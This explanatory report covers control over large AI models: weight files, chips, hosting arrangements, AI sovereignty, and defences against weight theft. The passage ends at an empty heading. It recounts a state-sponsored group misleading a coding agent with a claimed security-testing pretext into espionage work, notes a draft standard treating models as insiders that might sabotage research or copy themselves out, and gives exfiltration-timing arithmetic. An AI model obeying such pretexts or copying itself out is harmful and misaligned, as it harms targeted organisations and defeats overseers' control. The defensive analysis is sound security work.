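# Who can access, copy and shut down powerful AI models

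## Weights, chips and accounts: what it takes to run a large AI model

Control over an AI model means being able to decide who uses it, whose machines it runs on, who has copies of it, how it changes and when it stops. One party seldom has all of these powers. A bank may use a model every day but be unable to keep it running if the supplier withdraws it, and a university may have a complete copy of another model but lack the machines to run it. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest ones in the United States, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest that anybody may download. Governments have started to intervene. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.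 In such a dispute, each party's options depend on where the model's weights are, who has the chips to run them, and whose accounts people use to reach the model.

### A model is a file

To run a language model, software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The fixed numbers used in these calculations are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, so engineers don't write them in by hand. The model also needs code that describes how many layers there are and how they connect, but this code is tiny compared with the weights and is often public.

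The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits each one takes up:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte, at 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits it takes two terabytes, and at 4 bits half a terabyte, though the coarser rounding may make the model less accurate. Real file sizes are close to these estimates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models it has published, lists the largest at 379 billion parameters and 758 gigabytes, which matches the calculation for 16 bits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits, which should take 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, partly because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors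 alongside the weights.

Models of this size are no longer rare. Two other Chinese models had reached 1.6 trillion parameters before Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*, and Moonshot has since followed K3 with K3.1 Pro. Anthropic and its American rivals do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this by measuring how much factual knowledge a model's answers show. Its estimates for four versions of Kimi K2, all of which have one trillion parameters, range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. If closed models behave like Kimi, the method can estimate their sizes to within a factor of about two.

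The weights of a large model fit on a few consumer hard drives at most. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download. The copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was and works as before, so the owner loses only exclusive possession of the weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that whoever gets hold of the file can adapt it or sell its services at negligible further cost, after the developer has spent months of engineering and millions of dollars on it. This is why developers put effort into preventing theft.

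### Making a model and running one

Training finds the weights. The software starts with arbitrary numbers, has the model predict the next token in a huge body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 of these steps on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then had a shorter stage of training on selected material, followed by practice on tasks such as searching and using tools, in which an automatic check scored each attempt and training favoured what had worked. The team saved the weights about every 250 steps so that a crash would erase little progress, and a scheduled job copied the finished saves to Amazon's cloud storage. A large model therefore exists in many copies, at different stages of training, before any customer has seen it.

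Inference uses the finished weights to produce outputs, without changing them. It takes far less arithmetic than training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and inference about two. Active weights are the ones a token passes through. In most large models, which now have a mixture-of-experts design, these are only a fraction of the total (24 billion of the 379 billion here). By that rule, the main training stage took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A single top-end chip running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second would take some 170 years to do this, which is why developers use thousands at once. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 45 billion times fewer operations than that training stage.

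Training also takes more memory than the finished model, though the difference is smaller. During training, the K2-Horizon machines held each weight at 32 bits, along with a correction for it and two running averages used by the training method. If the averages also take 32 bits each, that makes 16 bytes per parameter, or six terabytes in all, compared with 758 gigabytes for the finished file.

Training a large model can take far more chips than running it. The French company Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The finished model runs on one machine, according to Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, and such a machine holds eight H200s. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how to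 run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on the same type of machine, which has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. The model's 4-bit version needs about 640 gigabytes, according to *Kimi K2.6*, a recipe from the makers of vLLM, a free program for serving models. The weights take up roughly 500 of those gigabytes, and each conversation's working data also needs room.

Kimi K3 is at the upper end of hardware requirements. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it "can barely fit" in one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and it needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack, which rents out machines, ran it on even older H100 chips the day after the weights came out. In Hyperstack's own test, the model was answering eleven minutes after the software started, using 32 chips rented for a total of $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. At the other extreme, *DeepInfer-Mac*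 (2026) describes running a model of about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 338 gibibytes of files on disk. Disks are far slower to read than chip memory, so this setup is poorly suited to serving customers.

These figures are all for one working copy. A service with millions of users has to run many copies at once, which makes the hardware bill enormous again. An organization with enough chips to run a model may therefore have far too few to replace a commercial service.

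### The path of one request

Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay with the developer or its cloud partner. They send requests over a network and never have access to the weights themselves. For example, a lawyer might ask a drafting tool built on Anthropic's Claude to summarise a contract. Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model, and the company that makes the tool is the deployer because it offers a service built on that model.

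The request depends on two accounts. The lawyer has one with the deployer, which can close it, cap its use or raise its price. The deployer has the other with Anthropic or a cloud company, and if the deployer loses that account, all the lawyers it serves lose access at once. The lawyer's firm may also limit which models its staff can use.

Next, the deployer's software sends the text and a secret key that identifies the account to an interface, a network address that accepts requests in a set format. The interface's operator checks the key, counts usage and may make heavy users wait. The operator can also retire a model, after which requests for it by name fail. The software developer Buytaert (2026) observes in *Responsibility follows control* that the provider of a hosted model also decides when to update the service, so the deployer may find a different model at the same address.

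Anthropic also runs automatic safety checks on every request to its Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for prohibited tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, the request usually goes to a less capable model in the Opus family, but some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer. The model itself may also decline a request. In both cases, the deployer's software receives a "refusal", and a further field names the classifier if there was one, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

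Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company sets the classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to the notes to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 35% of tasks triggered the fallback when Moonshot tested Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a set of programming tasks. Moonshot is a competitor and benchmark tasks are not ordinary use, but customers who pay for Fable 5 can evidently have many of their requests answered by another model.

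A request that passes the filters goes to the chips. The serving software has already loaded the weights from disk into chip memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. No single chip can hold a model of this size, so each holds a slice and they exchange results over fast links. Anthropic does not publish Claude's layout, but vLLM's layout for Kimi K3 is public. Its simplest version spreads the model over eight chips. Most of the weights are divided among 896 "experts", and each token passes through 16 of them. On a larger system, one user gets about 118 tokens a second, or 370 if a small helper model drafts tokens for the large one to check. The operator must choose between quick replies for a few people and slower ones for many. Whoever owns the machines can slow the service by supplying fewer, or end it by switching them off.

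The reply comes back the same way, a few tokens at a time. The filters can still interrupt it, and the deployer can edit, log or withhold it before the lawyer sees it. If the tool acts as an agent, meaning it carries out steps such as sending an email or deleting a file, the model's output is only a proposed command. The deployer's software and its permissions on other systems determine whether the command runs.

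### Four ways to supply a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the software for its own model and sells access directly. It commonly rents the chips, though, and in that case the servers and the cables between them belong to the host, the organization whose machines run the model. Jain and colleagues describe developers in this position as keeping control of the software while giving up physical control of the hardware.

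A developer can also provide its model to a cloud company, which offers the model to its own customers. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, customers choose among many companies' models and pay on a single Amazon bill, according to SemiAnalysis. *Data protection*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that Amazon owns, one for each developer in each region. The developer cannot enter these accounts and sees neither the customers' questions nor the answers. Amazon may also run its own automatic checks for abuse, which cover violations of both its terms and the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer who loses one route may still have others, unless Anthropic or a government with authority over it made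 the decision to cut off access.

In private deployment, the developer licenses the weights to the customer, who runs them in its own data centre or in a cloud account it controls. Poolside, which sells models for programming, documents a setup in which the model runs on chips in the customer's environment. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) argues that open models appeal to large organisations because they can audit, host and adapt them in an environment they own entirely. The licence for a privately deployed model may forbid further copies, but the customer's administrators can make them unless special hardware keeps the weights encrypted during use.

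The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights file for anyone to download. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes how an independent host prepared for Kimi K3 by finding machines, loading the weights and starting the serving software. Adapting that software to a new model design takes skilled work, but groups such as vLLM do it and give away the result. Willison counted seven providers already selling access through one marketplace when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence requires businesses that sell access, if they have over $20 million in revenue across twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with it first. Moonshot can sue the hosts it can find, but it has no way to switch off the model on their machines, and no developer can recall every copy of a file it has published.

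These arrangements overlap. Moonshot hosts and publishes Kimi K3, and Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller hosts offered Mistral Large 3 on the day anyone could first download it.

### The parties and their powers

The lawyer's request involves a developer, a host, a deployer and a user, and one company may fill several of these roles. Amazon hosts Claude, designs some of the chips it runs on and invests in Anthropic. A host may also be able to cancel its contract with the developer. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's share prospectus describes a contract, which either side can cancel, to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

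Chip makers have no part in individual requests, but they determine who can buy new machines and how soon. Jain and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has about 92% of the AI chip market. Developers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia, but this takes extra engineering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Claude runs on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that each kind needs its own adjustments.

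Governments own few of these machines and act mainly by giving orders to the owners. The government of the country where a developer is based can give orders to the developer, and so affect every service that depends on it. Roytburg (2026) discusses this risk with investors in mind in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. A foreign government has authority over hosts, deployers and users in its territory. For example, Buytaert cites an Axios report that US officials considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

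The table below shows who holds which power in practice, leaving governments aside. Querying a model means sending it requests and getting replies. The power to run it means being able to keep it working even if others refuse to cooperate, and the power to copy it means being able to make and keep another usable set of its weights. Changing it means altering its weights, and the power to stop it means being able to end its operation even if others want it to continue.

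| Arrangement | Query | Run | Copy | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | Users whom the developer admits | Developer, while it has chips | Developer | Developer | Developer; the owner of any rented machines |
| Cloud partner serves it | Customers whom the partner admits | Partner, on its own copy; developer, elsewhere | Developer; partner, within its contract | Developer | Partner, for its own copy; developer, through the contract |
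| Customer runs it under licence | People whom the customer admits | Customer, while it has chips | Developer; customer, though the licence may forbid it | Developer; customer, if the licence allows | Customer, for its own copy; developer, through the licence |
| Developer publishes the weights | Anyone with chips or a willing host | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone | Anyone with the skill and chips | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody, for all copies |

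## What sovereignty over an AI system means

A government whose ministries depend on a foreign developer, a foreign host and foreign chips holds few of these powers, and many governments in that position now say they want "AI sovereignty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. The French philosopher Jean Bodin gave the first systematic account of sovereignty in 1576, during a civil war between Calvinists and the Catholic monarchy. He thought a country so divided could hold together only under an authority that no other human authority could overrule.

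Authority here means a right to command, so a robber whom people obey out of fear does not have it. A police chief has this right but is not sovereign, because someone higher can overrule him. Sovereignty is territorial, so everyone inside the borders has to obey. It also means that foreigners may not interfere in how the sovereign governs.

One difficulty in applying territorial sovereignty to AI models is that identical copies of a model can sit in thirty countries. A state's supreme authority over a data centre on its own soil does not extend to copies of the same model across the border. The idea of a final say that outsiders cannot overrule still applies.

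### Powers, immunities and a definition

The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between powers and immunities helps make this precise. A person has a power if she can change someone's legal position by her own choice, and an immunity if others lack the power to change hers. A landowner has the power to sell her land and an immunity against her neighbour selling it, because nothing the neighbour signs will transfer it. If a court authorises a sheriff to sell the land to pay her debts, she loses her immunity against the sheriff, though she may still live there and nothing else has changed yet.

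Hohfeld also distinguished having a power from being free to use it. If the landowner has promised one neighbour never to sell to another, she can still make the sale, but she would break her promise. Similarly, a cloud company that promises never to cut off its customers can still do so, though the customers may then have a claim for damages.

Applied to models, these ideas mean that a party is sovereign over a model if it has the power to run the model, it has the power to stop it, and nobody else can override either decision. The third condition is an immunity. A hospital with its own weights, machines and generator can keep a model running after every supplier has withdrawn, but it is not sovereign over the model if a court can order it to switch the machines off. The immunity must also cover the decision to stop, so a party that shuts a model down is not sovereign over it if someone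 else can restart it from another copy.

This definition does not include the ability to change a model's weights, which some people would consider a flaw. A country could freely run and stop a foreign model and still have no say in how it answers questions about that country's history. But it could at least refuse to use a model it disliked, and the skill to retrain a model is of little use after losing access to it.

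### Legal authority and practical ability

The word "can" in the definition covers both legal authority and practical ability, and either may exist without the other. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The government's legal authority was clear, but knowledge of the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and it had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*

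The same paper describes a case of ability without authority. In 2025, a state-sponsored group told Anthropic's coding agent that it was taking part in defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group had no right to use the model this way, but it was able to until Anthropic detected the campaign.

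Full sovereignty over an AI system needs both legal authority and practical control. If a host withdraws a customer's access to a model without the right to do so, the customer goes without the model until a court restores access, which it may eventually do. If a state has only authority, people may ignore its orders.

### What people mean by "sovereign AI"

Few people who use the term mean anything this demanding. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, contrasts "harder" notions, which require every component of a country's AI to be domestic, with "softer" ones, which require the government to keep some control over its dependencies. Companies also use the term, usually to mean running AI on their own premises and avoiding reliance on one vendor.

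One common meaning of sovereignty is keeping data at home. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where hosting takes place and who has access. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) connects such aims to "interdependence sovereignty", a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. But a country can keep every record at home and still rely on a model that a foreign company can switch off. Storing data at home doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because the US CLOUD Act lets authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its control, wherever the data is (Chavez, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, 2026).

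Sovereignty can also mean local ownership of the machines, but this sense can mislead too. Under a 2024 deal, the Emirati company G42 owns data centres in the United Arab Emirates while Microsoft controls their operation (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, 2026). A data centre may be in one country, belong to a firm from another and contain chips from a third. Stanford HAI points out that people have used location, ownership and the origin of the chips as tests of "compute sovereignty".

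*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes the dominant view as measuring a state's sovereignty by how much of the technology it makes, owns and could make again. By that standard, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify. This standard treats making a model and being able to keep running it as the same thing. A country that could never have trained Kimi K3 can still run it if it has downloaded the model and bought enough chips. If a country trained its own model on rented foreign machines, it may be unable to run that model once the rental ends.

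For some users, sovereignty is mainly the freedom to leave a supplier. Malaysia hosts both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres, so it has an alternative if either the American or the Chinese supplier withdraws. But Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, observes that this also exposes infrastructure on Malaysian soil to both American and Chinese law, so Malaysia gains some power to run AI systems but loses some immunity from foreign law. In *Sovereign AI*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes tools for switching between models, chief executive John Dickerson describes sovereignty at the level of states, companies, communities and individuals. He advises keeping at least a fallback to a model that the user can run without the usual supplier.

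Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, presented the US government's version of AI sovereignty in February 2026. He told governments that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting American technology while their own firms caught up, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Chavez calls this a "deployment-layer conception", in which the buyer decides how to configure the system and which rules govern its use, but the advanced chips, the strongest models and much of the cloud remain American or under American control. In terms of the definition, the buyer can make many decisions about a running model but has no assurance that it will keep running.

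### Counting the projects

Governments have put money into sovereign AI projects. Chavez tracked roughly 40 government-backed projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. A newer count, which he and two co-authors wrote up for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists only 41 of those as new in 2026, so part of the rise since January seems to come from finding or reclassifying older projects. The count excludes the United States and China, according to the methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026).

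These totals measure government activity, which is often limited. Forty percent of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not operational. Of the projects that began in the first half of 2026, 80% concern infrastructure such as data centres. Most model-building projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. About 40% of all model-building projects train from scratch, but two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up less than 140 gigabytes and fits easily on one server. These countries could therefore run their own models quite cheaply, but they have given up capability to do so.

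### What the "sovereign" products deliver

Companies now sell products to meet the demand for AI sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI brief from July, surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and a selection of smaller firms sell under this label. It identifies Nvidia "AI factories", complete data centres built to the company's design, in 25 countries, and 18 national partnerships under OpenAI's programme for governments. Its main finding is that the products often change how customers depend on these companies without ending that dependence.

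The brief sorts the cloud products into three tiers. In the first, the American company owns and operates the cloud and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes the data unreadable to Microsoft. This gives the customer a power to stop, but no power to run anything if Microsoft shuts down the machines. In the second tier, a local company operates the cloud with Google's or Microsoft's technology, so that foreign authorities have less legal power over the operator. Clouds in the third tier are disconnected from the supplier's global network, and sometimes from the internet, and mostly serve defence and intelligence agencies. They come closest to giving the customer a power to run, although the brief reports doubts about how separate some of them are.

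OpenAI offers governments local access to its models and some adaptation to local needs, but governments cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Nvidia offers to let governments own and operate everything, but code written for its chips is expensive to move to a rival's. All the firms in this part of the survey, including the smaller ones, have some notable foreign dependency. For example, Sovereign Australia AI, a start-up that wants to build a model for Australia, relies on Nvidia chips.

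The survey draws mostly on the companies' own announcements, so it is better evidence of how they design and describe their products than of what would happen to a customer in a real cut-off. The brief discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one of the brief's four authors is a consultant to Google. Its conclusion is not flattering to the donors.

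### Four hard cases

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips rented from a foreign company has its own copy of the weights. Nobody can take that copy back, and the ministry can stop running it at any time. But the ministry needs a provider to keep running the model. If its provider ends the contract, it may be able to restore service quickly with another, as Hyperstack's test with Kimi K3 suggests. If every provider with enough chips is under the same government, however, there may be no alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep both lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, which they estimate would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. Purchased chips keep working even if the seller refuses to supply more, so a ministry that owned its chips could run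 the model for years, with capacity declining as the machines failed.

A company can own its weights and still have to obey its government. Anthropic can run and stop its own models as long as it has chips, but the US order of June 2026 showed that it lacks immunity. In such a case neither side is fully sovereign, because the government has a power to stop the models and the company has most of the power to run them. The government can order the company to stop without having any weights, chips or engineers of its own. To run a model against the company's wishes, it would need all three, or some way of making the company's staff do the work.

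A person who runs a small model on a laptop comes close to sovereignty over it. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes at 4 bits each, and Mozilla.ai distributes llamafile, a tool that packs a model and the software to run it into a single file. The owner can run the model with no network connection and stop it by closing the lid. Her government could ban the model, but it would have to find her laptop to enforce the ban. She has more practical control over this weak model than a large bank has over the much stronger one it pays for.

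The last case is a model with thousands of copies held by people who do not know each other. Each of them can run and stop their own copy, but nobody, including the developer who published the model, can stop every copy. By the definition, nobody is sovereign over the model, though many people may be sovereign over their own copies. Anyone who claims or denies sovereignty over an AI system therefore has to say whether they mean the model wherever it exists, one installation of it, or a job that some model does.

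### Why running and stopping come apart

There is a simple reason why one party so often has a power to stop without a power to run. A working model needs weights, chips, electricity, staff and usually a network, all at the same time, and whoever can withhold any one of these can stop it. Suppose that a service needs ten inputs from ten suppliers, and that each supplier has a 99% chance of continuing through the year, independently of the others. The chance that the service runs without interruption is

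0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

With two interchangeable suppliers for each input, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand, and the service's chance of lasting the year rises to about 99.9%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation does not hold if one government can give orders to both suppliers.

Additional copies of a model make it easier to keep running and harder to shut down. If a hundred independent operators have the weights, the model stays available until all of them stop running it. Having many suppliers and copies therefore helps a party that wants to be sure of running a model, but hinders one that wants to be sure of stopping it. A party seeking sovereignty over a model wants to be sure of both, which is possible only if it controls its own backups. An ally that holds a copy can help keep the model running, but may also refuse to shut it down.

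### Can any country be fully sovereign?

Tanner and colleagues, whose report comes from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, argue that complete sovereignty is out of reach for almost any country. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country is fully sovereign over AI only if it controls everything that its AI systems depend on.
2. Those systems depend on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models and skilled people.
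3. A few firms or countries dominate the supply of some of these, and no country has all of them to itself.
4. Economies of scale and the international character of research make it impractical for one country to build everything that it lacks.
5. So full sovereignty is impractical for almost every country.

The third premise is well supported. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, yet even they rely on foreign machines for printing chips and on factories in Taiwan. The fourth premise is true of the newest chips and the strongest models. A single training run for such a model is on course to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. The premise is weaker for older capabilities, because the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by half about every eight months, or to an eighth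 in two years, according to an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Both think tanks take donations from technology companies that benefit from open markets, but others can check the facts about supply behind these premises.

The first premise is the doubtful one. Sovereignty in Bodin's France was a matter of who had the final say, and the country did not have to mine all its own iron to be sovereign. No modern state makes everything that its army or hospitals use. Defenders of the premise can answer that an import threatens a state's final say once the supplier can use it to force obedience. Some imports do work this way, but it matters how fast the threat takes effect. A country that loses its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has, whereas a country that loses access to a hosted model can no longer use it at all. The argument treats both as failures of sovereignty, so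 a government cannot use it to decide which to worry about first.

Sovereignty over AI is often treated as a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) models it as a quantity that depends on four things: data, computing infrastructure, control over models, and norms such as safety rules. A government divides a limited budget among the four to get as much sovereignty as it can. This captures the trade-offs, but the result depends heavily on how the four scores are combined. If they are combined as a weighted sum, a country with excellent data, models and rules but no chips gets a respectable total, although it cannot run any models. The lowest of the four scores would better measure a country's power to run them.

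An older objection comes from the political theorist Alan James, who held that sovereignty is either wholly present or wholly absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, authority can be supreme over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for instance, are sovereign over defence but not over their currencies. In the same way, a state could have the final say over the model that translates its court papers and none over the model that searches its software for flaws. Judging sovereignty function by function also addresses Stanford HAI's doubt that "control" is a useful organising principle, since the same control can serve quite different goals. For each function, a government can ask what would happen if a given supplier or foreign authority refused, how long the work could continue, and whether a weaker model would do.

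Weaker models can do some work very well. Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, is well behind the strongest models. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that national plans may depend on distinguishing such "good enough" uses from those that need the strongest models. It finds that many governments have not yet done this.

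Cyber defence is a less clear case. Much of it, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model available, but how good a model needs to be also depends on the attacker. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in July 2026 in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on about twenty tasks on average. A country that could run Kimi K3 on its own chips would have been sovereign over its defensive model but still exposed to anyone with access to a better one.

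## How weights are protected from theft, and how they leak

The owner of a closed model keeps its lead only while nobody else has the weights. Anyone who has them can easily copy them, so the owner's power lies mainly in keeping others from doing so. A thief can run the model without the filters, account checks and usage caps that customers face. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, the thief needs little more than enough chips and a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. By RAND's count, a leading model had permanently leaked once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and Mistral AI, in early 2024.

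### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND's report, the source of most of the field's vocabulary, draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, only five of which are specific to AI. The rest threaten any company with valuable secrets, and they range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Another is stealing a less well guarded copy, which is a real worry for AI developers because training leaves many saved versions of a model. A thief needs only one route that works, so strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another.

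The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
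| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Tightly controlled access, software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
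| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 is defined as one that can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but the definition of SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops most attackers in its class. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

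The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. For the highest, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

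### Where the companies stand

Outside estimates put the leading developers near SL3, but the evidence for this is thin. RAND offered its lists of measures as rough guidance, not as a standard that an auditor could certify. Companies keep the details of their defences confidential because attackers could use them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, present their method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. One of them works at Anthropic, but they took SL3 as a starting point and did not measure any company's security.

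The small number of publicly known thefts is also weak evidence that weights are secure. Most advanced intruders stay in a system undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even if the estimates are right, SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, and the top cyber powers can each run operations one class above that more than 100 times a year.

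### Building for SL5

In the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what the top security level, SL5, would involve. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

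The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI systems run experiments in confined environments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", smaller networks for the machines that train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody can enter commands interactively. A hardware device caps how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Shielded rooms and racks stop radio emissions from leaking information.

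Much of this has a long lead time. Rooms that meet the standards for handling secret intelligence need planning before construction, and chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it. Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host machine's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. A company that waited until its models clearly needed this protection would be years late. The task force therefore wants companies to start on the slow parts now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

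Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. If none can, training one model across several sites may be impossible, or may require something like their speculative suggestion of carrying each day's updates between sites on physical drives. They also count the models as potential insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but they leave measures specific to this threat to a later version.

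### How long a theft takes

The cap on outgoing data works because a model is much larger than most things that people steal over a network. The time needed is

time = size of the file in bits ÷ (compression factor × speed in bits per second)

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to transfer it at one gigabit per second, or about 93 days at one megabit per second. Compressing the weights fourfold first would cut the 93 days to 23.

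A defender can also choose how long a theft should take and calculate the cap on outgoing data from that. For a one-terabyte file to take ten years to leave, the cap has to be about 25 kilobits per second. At about 16 bits per token of text, that allows some 1,600 tokens a second, enough for 13 people at once at the single-user speed that vLLM gives for Kimi K3. That is too little for a public service with millions of users, but a research team could accept it for its most sensitive model, especially if the enclave removes the model's long working notes before sending an answer, as the draft standard suggests.

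RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some called such caps very useful, with almost no side effects, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They may partly have been thinking of different systems, since a cap that suits an internal model can severely disrupt a public one. The rest of the disagreement depends on how much a thief can compress the weights and how much a defender can reduce legitimate traffic.

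### What compression does for each side

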